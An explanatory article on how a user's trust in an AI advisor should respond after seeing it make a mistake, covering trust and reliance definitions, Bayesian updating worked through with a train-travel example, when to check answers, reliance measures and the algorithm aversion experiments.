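# How user trust in AI advisors should respond after visible errors

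## What do trust, reliance and a visible error mean here?

An AI advisor is any system, from a statistical model to a chatbot, whose output a person may accept, adjust or reject before making a decision. A person who has seen an advisor make a mistake still has to decide what to do with its next answer. Researchers have studied that decision for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers and more recently with chatbots.

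A traveller plans a week of train journeys with a chatbot's help. Its first nine answers, about tickets, routes and luggage, are correct. It then tells the traveller that a museum opens on Mondays, but on Monday the traveller finds the doors locked. The traveller's next question is whether twenty minutes is long enough to change trains in Milan for the last departure of the day. The traveller can accept the chatbot's answer, check it with the railway, allow extra time, or stop asking the chatbot.

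### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the advisor, in this case how dependable the chatbot is about train connections. Trust is the user's attitude, a belief or feeling about how dependable the chatbot is, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Both depend on the task, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), since a person may trust the same party with one job and not with another. Reliance is the user's behaviour, so the traveller who books the tight connection on the chatbot's advice relies on it regardless of how much they trust it.

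Some philosophers object to using the word trust for machines. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes the view that people can genuinely trust only other persons, so talk of trusting a machine is a category mistake and reliance is the better word. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Russell Hardin as saying that he would not, in the usual sense, trust an automaton programmed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. The objection is strong when trust means counting on someone's goodwill. Experiments on advice need only a narrower sense of trust, roughly how likely a person thinks the next answer is to be right, and people can hold that sort of belief about a chatbot or a thermometer.

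The experimenters took much of their vocabulary from research on automation, which Lee and See brought together in *Trust in automation* (2004). Lee and See were concerned with two kinds of failure, for which they used the existing terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse was the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Their example of disuse was paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. They argued that good design should aim for appropriate reliance, which avoids both failures. They also treated trust as an attitude towards a machine, shaped by beliefs about it. That attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore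 trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but leave it running because they are too busy or have too little confidence in their own skill.

Chatbot users can end up in that second position too. Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations from human experts and from AI (*Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, 2026). The students thought teaching assistants were more credible but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it a lot. One student called it terrible at maths, then said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists, but they are too few to show how common it is.

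Surveys suggest that trust and use usually go together, with plenty of exceptions. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) reports a November 2025 poll of 1,090 American adults, in which 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it. One in five daily users therefore had little or no trust. Trust and use diverge more among software developers. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which draws on a survey of more than 49,000 developers, reports that their use of AI tools was rising while their trust in the output fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used the tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted their accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Use is also not quite the same as reliance, because a developer who uses an AI tool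 all day but tests every line may rely on it very little.

The same gap appears in laboratory experiments. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people's stated trust in an aid poorly predicted how they used its advice, although other studies found the two closely related. So a study that finds lower trust ratings after an error does not show that people will treat the next answer differently.

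### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers often observe reliance directly with a design called the judge-advisor system, which Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. The participant, called the judge, first estimates some quantity alone, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final estimate, which may repeat the first one, copy the advice or differ from both. The advisor was originally another person, but in more recent studies it is often an algorithm.

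The usual measure of reliance in this design is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the participant's first estimate is 100 kilometres, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 120. The participant has moved 20 of the 40 kilometres towards the advice, so the weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. Staying at 100 gives 0 and adopting 140 gives 1. The weight can also fall outside this range, as a final estimate of 150 gives 1.25 and one of 90 gives −0.25. If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

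The weight measures how far a person moved, but whether the move was wise depends on the correct answer. The participant should have moved all the way to the advice if the cities are 140 kilometres apart, and not at all if they are 100 kilometres apart. Averaging the two estimates is a good policy when they are independent and about equally accurate, because their errors partly cancel. People typically move less than halfway. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

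An average weight can hide very different behavior. A participant who ignores the advice on seven trials out of ten and copies it on the other three has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever giving an answer between their own and the advisor's. Love and colleagues recount that when Soll and Larrick plotted individual trials, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Love and colleagues' own experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display over many trials, each with a machine's recommendation, and averaging was the most common strategy. So if the mean weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after a mistake, every user may have halved their reliance, or half of the users may have stopped using the advice entirely.

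Some experiments use choices instead of numbers, because much advice is not numerical. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 participants which of two pictures they had seen earlier. Participants chose, read an automated aid's suggestion of left or right, chose again, and learned whether their final choice was correct. They rated their trust in the aid after each of the 40 trials. The design thus measures both reliance (whether the person switched) and trust on each trial.

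*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In 20 of them, participants decided once before the advice and again after it, since without an initial answer it is hard to tell whether the advice changed anything. Requiring that initial answer is artificial, as chatbot users often ask because they don't have one yet. Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on novices, so the results may carry over poorly to a doctor or an engineer at work.

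### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated trust

Overreliance is following advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed. Raees and Papangelis use the definitions that experimenters find easiest to score, counting acceptance of incorrect advice as overreliance and rejection of correct advice as underreliance. But if the chatbot is right about connections 95 times in 100 and the traveller has no better source, following it every time is sensible, even though five of those 100 decisions would be scored as overreliance. Lee and See accepted that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad. Appropriate reliance is better understood as following right advice and rejecting wrong advice as far as the available information allows. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of it.

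Calibrated trust is trust that matches the advisor's reliability on the kind of question at hand. Lee and See called trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They used the term resolution for how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user's trust has poor resolution if they trust an advisor that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

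Another property of trust is specificity, which is whether trust attaches to the right part of a system. Lee and See reported that in simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But a control panel shows the controllers separately, whereas a chatbot answers questions about museums, trains and medicines in the same window. A traveller who notices a mistake in one answer has to guess whether it makes the chatbot's other answers less reliable.

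A fall in trust after an error improves calibration only if trust was too high to begin with and does not drop too far. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on asking chatbots health questions, warns that lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of judging better when to use it.

### What makes an error visible

A visible error is a wrong piece of advice that the user learns was wrong. Users learn this most directly from ground-truth feedback, which is information about the right answer that comes from outside the advisor, such as finding a museum locked after the advisor said it was open. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* why such feedback is often poor. Feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may come late. When a job application fails, the chatbot's suggestions about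 the cover letter are only one of many possible causes. Users may never get a decisive answer to historical, interpersonal or political questions.

Without outside feedback, users have to work from weaker signals. A chatbot may contradict itself, which proves that at least one of its answers was wrong but not which one. It may also contradict something the user believes, but this signal is reliable only when the user is right. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues picked some questions that each participant had answered wrongly and with great confidence. An advisor that answers such a question correctly will look mistaken to the participant until the right answer is revealed.

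The errors that users see are therefore a biased sample of the errors that occur, which can mislead users about where a chatbot is reliable. In a hypothetical example, a user asks 50 questions on a subject they know well and 50 on one they do not. The chatbot gets 5 of the familiar questions wrong, and the user catches 4. It gets 10 of the unfamiliar ones wrong, and the user catches 1. The user has seen 5 mistakes in 100 answers, 4 of them on the familiar subject. The chatbot has actually made 15, and its error rate is twice as high on the unfamiliar subject, where it seemed more reliable.

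The user's own reliance biases the sample further. Lee and See described a loop in which people who distrust a machine do not use it, so they learn little about what it can do. In the same loop, people who trust it highly may monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

Survey answers about errors have the same problem. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure reflects the inaccuracies people noticed, or believed they noticed, and leaves out any they accepted as accurate. Experiments are needed to measure how often users miss errors.

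### Different ways of being wrong

The locked door shows the traveller that something went wrong, but the cause could be one of several faults. The chatbot may have given a wrong fact about a real museum, which closes on Mondays. It may have misunderstood the request and given the correct hours of a museum with the same name in another city. In that case the wording of the question may have contributed to the error, and asking again more precisely may be enough. A fabrication is a different fault, in which the chatbot describes something that doesn't exist, such as a night train that no railway runs or a court case that no court heard. Often the user discovers it only by looking for the thing and failing to find it.

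A forecast can fail even when nothing was wrong with it. If the chatbot puts the chance of rain at 20% and it rains, the forecast may still have been sound, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see rain on one in five of the days it gave that figure. Had the chatbot put the chance at zero, the rain would have proved it wrong. To find out whether the rain forecasts are any good, the traveller would need to count how often it rained over many days with a 20% forecast. Yang and colleagues describe a well-documented tendency called outcome bias, in which people judge the same decision to be worse when it happens to turn out badly, in some experiments even when they know the odds. Bailey and colleagues found that, when the advisor was described neutrally, people also gave more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective matters, such as stock forecasts, than to advice on quantities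 with one correct answer.

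## How far should one error lower a user's trust?

Trust here means the probability that a user gives to the advisor's next answer being right. How far it should fall after a mistake depends on how much the user already knew about the advisor and on what the mistake suggests about its other answers. Both can be turned into numbers with Bayes' rule, which states how a person should revise a belief when new evidence arrives. A hypothesis gains probability if it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did, and loses probability if it made it less likely.

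### Updating an error rate

In the simplest case, an advisor has a fixed chance of being right, the user does not know that chance, and the answers are independent of one another. Statisticians usually represent the user's uncertainty about the chance with a beta distribution, a curve over all the values from 0% to 100%. Its shape depends on two numbers, s and f, which act as counts of past successes and failures. Each correct answer adds one to s, each wrong answer adds one to f, and the user should expect the next answer to be right with probability s / (s + f). The counts can include imaginary answers that represent the user's initial belief, so a user who has only heard good things about a chatbot might start with a belief worth ten answers without having checked any.

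Suppose two users both think a chatbot is right 95% of the time. One has checked 100 answers and found 95 of them correct. The other's belief is worth only ten answers, which makes the counts 9.5 and 0.5. Both then see one error:

belief worth 100 answers: 95 / (95 + 6) = 94.1%

belief worth 10 answers: 9.5 / (9.5 + 1.5) = 86.4%

After one error, the experienced user loses about one percentage point of trust and the inexperienced user nearly nine. If trust stands at m and the user's belief carries the weight of n answers, an error lowers trust by m / (n + 1) and a correct answer raises it by (1 − m) / (n + 1). At 95% trust, an error lowers trust 19 times as much as a correct answer raises it, so a user who reacts much more strongly to mistakes than to successes is not necessarily biased. Both users need 19 more correct answers to return to exactly 95%, because 95% accuracy means one error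 in every 20 answers. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) gave failures extra weight to fit how people's trust in drones changed, but that weight describes how people behave and is not part of Bayes' rule.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured the strength of a person's belief about an AI's accuracy as an equivalent number of observed answers, n. They asked participants how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were correct, and how accurate if it were wrong. For someone who reasons with a beta distribution, the gap between the two estimates is 1 / (n + 1). A gap of nine percentage points implies an n of about 10, and a gap of one point implies about 100.

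### One error as a sign of a hidden defect

The beta calculation treats the advisor as equally error-prone on every question. A chatbot may instead be sound on most subjects and badly flawed on one, perhaps because its timetables for one country are out of date. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has such a defect on train connections. A defective chatbot gets 30% of these questions wrong and a sound one gets 2% wrong. The overall chance of an error is then 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 4.8%, close to the 5% in the earlier example. The user sees one error:

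chance of a defect = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.048 = 62.5%

expected error rate = 0.625 × 0.30 + 0.375 × 0.02 = 19.5%

After a single mistake, the user rationally estimates that the next answer is four times as likely to be wrong as before. One error justifies such a large change because a defective chatbot is 15 times as likely as a sound one to make it. A second error in a row would raise the chance of a defect to 96%.

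A correct answer is weaker evidence than an error, since it is only 1.4 times as likely to come from a sound chatbot as from a defective one. But about eight correct answers together offset one error. After ten, the chance of a defect falls to about 5% and the expected error rate to 3.5%, which is lower than before the mistake.

| The user's belief before the error | Trust before | After one error | After ten more correct answers |
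|---|---|---|---|
| One error rate, worth 100 answers | 95.0% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| One error rate, worth 10 answers | 95.0% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| 10% chance of a hidden defect | 95.2% | 80.5% | 96.5% |

All three users apply Bayes' rule correctly and start at nearly the same level of trust, yet one loses a single point and another loses almost 15. The size of the drop alone therefore doesn't prove that a user overreacted or was complacent. The recovery can reveal more, because someone who suspected a defect should regain trust quickly once the answers check out. If a user's trust is still at 80% after ten checked successes, these assumptions don't justify it.

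The result also depends on how suspicious the user was initially. If the initial chance of a defect is 1% instead of 10%, one error raises it to only 13% and the expected error rate to 5.7%. Previous correct answers also lower the chance of a defect. The traveller in the earlier example had received nine correct answers before the wrong one about the museum. If all ten answers had concerned the same subject, the nine correct ones would have cut the chance of a defect from 10% to about 0.5%, and the error would have raised it to only 7.5%. The order of the answers doesn't affect this result as long as the chatbot does not change.

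### Why some errors count for more than others

How far an error should lower trust depends on how much more likely an unreliable advisor was than a reliable one to make it. If an advisor tells a traveller that a museum is open, but a burst pipe closed it that morning, a reliable advisor would have made the same mistake, so the traveller has no reason to lower their trust. Mistakes on questions that almost every advisor gets wrong are weak evidence of unreliability for the same reason. A failed forecast is usually moderate evidence. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days when a good forecaster puts the chance of rain at 20%, but on half of the days when a poor forecaster gives that figure. Rain after such a forecast is then 2.5 times as likely with the poor forecaster, so a user who saw a 10% chance that their forecaster was poor should raise it to about 22%.

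The severity of an error should mostly affect whether users check the next answer, rather than how accurate they think the chatbot is. Missing a train is worse than finding a museum locked, but the harm from a mistake does not by itself show how often the chatbot makes them. Users who lower their estimate of its accuracy because an error was harmful, and then weigh the harm again when deciding whether to check the next answer, count it twice. Severity does bear on accuracy when the mistake is one that a sound chatbot would hardly ever make. If a defective chatbot sends people to a nonexistent station in 10% of its answers and a sound one does so in 0.1%, a user who thought there was a 10% chance that the chatbot was defective should raise that to 92% after one such answer.

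Errors can also share a cause. Five wrong departure times may all come from one outdated timetable, in which case the user has seen one fault five times. Similarly, 100 correct answers about one city are weak evidence of accuracy about the next. Survey statisticians treat n answers with a pairwise correlation of ρ as about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 answers are about as informative as nine independent ones. A user with a seemingly long record to go on may therefore have reason to react to an error almost as strongly as the inexperienced user above.

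Deciding which answers to count together is harder. Counting only answers about train connections would leave the traveller with almost no evidence, but counting answers to every travel question would mix subjects on which the chatbot's reliability may differ greatly.

Biswas and colleagues tested whether people carry their trust in an AI from one task to the next. They gave 240 participants the same simulated AI for three tasks. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures, and participants saw the correct answer after every trial. Participants whose belief about the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because one system gave all the answers and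 participants could not know that the experimenters had set its accuracy separately for each task. Mistakes in grammar could reasonably count as some evidence that it would be poor at travel planning. How much they should count depends on how well a system's performance on one task predicts its performance on another, which most users do not know.

Software updates also weaken old evidence. A user whose chatbot has just changed might keep the estimate of 95% but treat it as if it were based on ten answers instead of 100, so that the next error lowers the estimate by nearly nine points instead of one. The previous version's mistakes should likewise count for less against the new one.

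### When the user only suspects an error

These calculations all assume that the user knows the answer was wrong, but often the user has only an opinion to compare it with. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, distinguish between reliability estimates based on known outcomes and those based on how well a source's reports fit what a person already believes. They compare two models of the second kind.

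In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model in which a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. Let r be the user's probability that the source is reliable, h the probability that its claim is true, and a the chance that a randomiser would make the claim, normally 0.5. After the source makes the claim:

new probability that the source is reliable = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

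Suppose the traveller is 90% sure that the chatbot is reliable but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the museum opens on Mondays. The chatbot says that it does. The formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.05), so the probability that the chatbot is reliable falls to 64%. The probability that the museum opens on Mondays rises from 10% to 68%. The traveller should become less confident in both the chatbot and their own opinion.

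If the traveller then finds the doors locked, h is zero and so is the probability that the chatbot is reliable. In this model, one proven error destroys all trust because reliable sources never make mistakes. Merdes and colleagues consider the model plausible as a minimal picture of a source that a person knows almost nothing about. It does not suit a chatbot that everyone expects to be wrong now and then, so the defect example gave the sound chatbot an error rate of 2%.

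The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, so it should cope better with a fallible source. It usually represents the user's uncertainty about reliability with a beta distribution. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) tested the model with simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*. Merdes and colleagues extended these simulations to Bovens and Hartmann's model. A simulated agent received ten reports on one claim from a single source and revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each one. A comparison agent kept its trust fixed at about two-thirds.

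When the agents started with no idea whether the claim was true, adjusting trust made their final beliefs hardly any more accurate than leaving it fixed. None of them could recognise a source that was consistently wrong. They started with some trust, so they came to believe the false reports, and each further false report then agreed with their beliefs and made the source look more reliable. Knowing how often such claims were true helped under some conditions but left large errors under others. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish reliability without a relevant set of past predictions to compare with outcomes.

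People nevertheless seem to reason somewhat like this. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied how a message's content and its source's apparent reliability affect each other, and an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise a source's reliability. There are hints of the same reasoning with AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that after an AI recommendation contradicted a participant's firm belief and barely moved it, participants changed their minds on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. The paper calls this evidence only suggestive, because such rounds were concentrated among people who rarely changed their minds anyway. The simulations imply that when an answer merely sounds wrong, a user has more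 reason to check it than to trust the advisor less.

### Deciding whether to follow, check or reject the next answer

A lower estimate of the AI's accuracy need not change what the user does. If the traveller's trust in the chatbot falls from 95.2% to 80.5%, but their own guesses about Italian railway connections are right 60% of the time, the chatbot is still the better guide. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a person can't detect a pattern in the errors, the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. Judging each answer separately helps only if the user can tell to some extent which ones are wrong.

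The user can also check. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer in time to act on it. It is then worthwhile when

chance of an error × loss from acting on it > cost of checking

Looking up a café's opening hours takes a minute or two, which the traveller values at €1. Walking to a closed café would waste time worth €4. The error raises the expected loss from trusting the chatbot from €0.19 (4.8% of €4) to €0.78 (19.5% of €4). That is still less than €1, so the traveller should not bother to check.

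Missing the last train from Milan would cost €200 for a hotel and a new ticket, while looking up the connection again costs €1. The expected loss from not checking was €9.60 before the error and is €39 after it. Both exceed €1, so the traveller should check now and should have checked before the error too.

With a check that costs €1, the break-even loss falls from about €21 to about €5 when the error rate rises from 4.8% to 19.5%. The mistake should therefore change the traveller's habits only on questions where a wrong answer would cost between those two amounts. The same rule applies to a doctor or a lawyer, although their losses are much harder to price. A person who keeps following low-stakes advice after an error, or who already checked high-stakes advice, may therefore be responding well even if their behaviour doesn't visibly change.

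Real checks miss some errors, and correcting an error takes work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include both in a model of a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The value of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the worker notices, times the average gain from redoing the task. If the AI is wrong 35% of the time, the worker notices half of its errors, and redoing the task gains eight units, checking is worth 0.35 × 0.5 × 8 = 1.4 units. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice between a cheap check and a stronger one. The stronger check is worthwhile only if its extra cost does not exceed the extra losses it prevents. Suppose the chance of an error is 19.5%, and an uncaught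 error loses €200. If phoning the railway catches 95% of errors and checking its website catches 80%, phoning is worth about €6 more than checking the website (0.15 × 0.195 × €200).

An imperfect check is also useless if no result would change the decision, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves for AI agents that rely on stored information. Suppose the traveller can avoid the risky connection by taking an earlier train, at a cost of €30 in lost time. Instead of asking the railway, they ask a second chatbot that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first's. The chance that the original answer is wrong falls from 19.5% to 2.6% if the second chatbot agrees with it, and rises to 69% if it disagrees. The second opinion can therefore help only if missing the last train would cost between about €44 and €1,145. Below that range, the traveller should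 risk the connection even if the chatbots disagree. Above it, they should take the earlier train even if the chatbots agree, because a 2.6% risk is still too high.

At €200, the second opinion lowers the traveller's expected cost from €30 to about €12. Without it, the traveller should take the earlier train and lose €30, since the expected loss from the connection is €39. But the benefit disappears if both chatbots rely on the same outdated timetable, because they will then give the same wrong answer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a checker that is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases, but in up to 100% of cases when it shares the failure of the systems it checks. The paper also shows that when checks take equal resources and only some cases can be checked, the best place to start is where a check is expected to remove the most error.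 In *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, whether a reader accepts, checks or discards an item depends on trust, the stakes and how much effort the reader has left.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the general form of this three-way choice. They assume that a quick signal gives the probability that an answer is right, and that a slow check shows for certain whether it is. Accepting a wrong answer, rejecting a right one and checking each have their own cost. They prove that the best policy needs only two thresholds. The user accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and checks those in between. Suppose checking costs €1, accepting a wrong answer costs €20 and rejecting a right one costs €5. The user should then accept answers that are more than 95% likely to be right, reject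 those that are less than 20% likely and check the rest.

The quick signal has to be calibrated, but calibration is not enough. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time and attached "95% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the label wouldn't help the user choose which answers to check. Kiyani and colleagues define sharpness as how often a signal is close to 0% or 100%. After an error, a sharp and well-calibrated signal would let the user check only the doubtful answers instead of becoming warier of them all.

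Only checked answers add to the counts of successes and failures, a benefit of checking that the simple threshold leaves out. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts its thresholds only after a slow check returns a result, so it also sends a small random share of apparently clear cases to be checked. People could do the same. An occasional check on a low-stakes question may take more effort than that answer justifies, but it helps show whether the last error was a fluke or part of a pattern. This matters most for users whose existing belief about the advisor carries only as much weight as a few observed answers.

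Thresholds also make it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. In the model that Huang and colleagues analyse, a very small difference in a worker's ability to check can change the best choice from handing over all the work unchecked to handing it over with checks or doing it alone. So a user who stops following a chatbot after one mistake may have become only slightly less confident in it. In the same model, workers can rationally check less than their employer would want, because the employer bears losses that the workers do not.

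### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues object that simply counting accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice cannot distinguish a person whom the advice persuaded from one who already had the same answer. They therefore use the judge-advisor design, leave out the cases in which participant and advisor agree, and calculate two proportions from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

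relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers selected the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. With explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's verdict, they were 39% and 69%. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

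The participants' high relative self-reliance seems to have come mostly from a reluctance to switch at all. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements, without looking at the advice, would score 30% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. Participants without explanations had almost the same scores, switching to 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice. Those with explanations switched to 39% of the correct advice and 31% of the wrong advice, so they were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

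When an advisor is usually right, people can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance by following more advice, even if they choose which advice to follow at random. A higher score therefore doesn't show that they judge advice better. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

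Researchers do not agree on names for the outcomes either. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the competing schemes. When a person abandons a wrong answer for correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", but it counts as "beneficial over-reliance" in a scheme that measures how far technology dominates the final decision. Raees and Papangelis found little research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

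Schemmer and colleagues also count overall reliance as appropriate only when a person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Their participants did not meet this standard, and sometimes no one can. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a person's independent judgement adds nothing, the best a user can do is follow every answer and match the AI's accuracy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal user. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The ideal user sees the same case, advice and initial human answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the likelier one. The ideal user's level of reliance is the appropriate one, even though some of those choices will turn out to be wrong.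 Allowing for such errors is the framework's main advantage over scores based only on whether the advice turned out to be correct.

The shortfall between a real person and the ideal user has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In a hypothetical example, a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time. The chatbot is right on 90% of the 60 questions about trains and 40% of the 40 about museums. The ideal user follows it only on trains and gets 54 + 24 = 78 right, while a user who always follows it gets 70 right.

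Anna follows the chatbot on 60 questions, the ideal number, but picks them at random. She gets 54 right on average, and her entire shortfall of 24 is discrimination loss. Ben has just seen the chatbot make a mistake and follows it on only 30 questions, all about trains. He gets 27 of those right, along with 3 of the other 30 train questions and 24 of the museum questions, also for a total of 54. His shortfall is all reliance loss. Telling them to trust the chatbot less would not help either of them, because Anna needs help telling the two subjects apart and Ben needs to know that the chatbot is better on trains than he now believes.

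Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers had suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. The participants did follow the AI more than the ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the gap between their performance and the ideal user's came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal user could hardly improve on always following it.

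The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit the many people who settle on a number in between. The ideal user's score is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed results as if they were the true probabilities, which overstates the ideal user's score, though they report the same conclusions from a more cautious estimate. A bigger problem when studying errors is that the ideal user knows from the start how reliable the advisor is on each kind of case. Someone who has seen only ten answers, one of them wrong, doesn't know this, and could draw exactly the right conclusion from the evidence and still show a large reliance loss.

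Biswas and colleagues score the change in belief instead. They calculate how far each person's estimate should have moved after each answer, given how many observed answers their initial belief was worth, and compare that with how far it did move. If the ratio of actual to expected movement is 1, people are updating exactly as the beta distribution requires; their participants moved about half that far. Of these measures, this one is closest to the question of how trust should respond to an error, but it ignores how serious the mistakes are and assumes a single error rate for each task. It would count a participant as overreacting if their trust fell sharply after one error, even if they had good reason to suspect a hidden defect.

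## Do people abandon an AI advisor after seeing it make a mistake?

In the experiments that made this question well known, many people who watched a statistical model make errors then chose a less accurate human forecaster, even when they had seen the human make larger errors. Researchers call this preference for a worse-performing human "algorithm aversion." Other experiments have found no aversion, or a preference for the algorithm. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants had seen of the algorithm and what the experimenters let them do with its advice.

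### The forecasting experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw facts about real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile among classmates on a measure of later success. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same facts, and they told participants it was sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts".

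The experiment began with an unpaid round covering 15 students. One group saw the model's forecast for each student and then the true percentile. A second group made their own forecasts and saw the true percentiles, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped the round. Everyone then chose either their own forecasts or the model's to set their pay for all of the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They received no feedback during these ten forecasts.

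The choices in the table come from *An example data analysis*, an online guide that reproduces the study's results from the original data. The other figures are from the paper. A hit is a forecast within five percentiles of the actual value.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) | Hits expected from the model | Hits expected from themselves |
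|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |

Overall, 64% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 24% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes barely affected people's choices.

Dietvorst and his co-authors repeated the student task with 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. They also turned away from the model after seeing it err, so pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. But they bet on the model more often than people choosing between it and themselves. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, had participants rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants saw or made ten practice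 forecasts, then bet on one forecast that paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Again, seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it.

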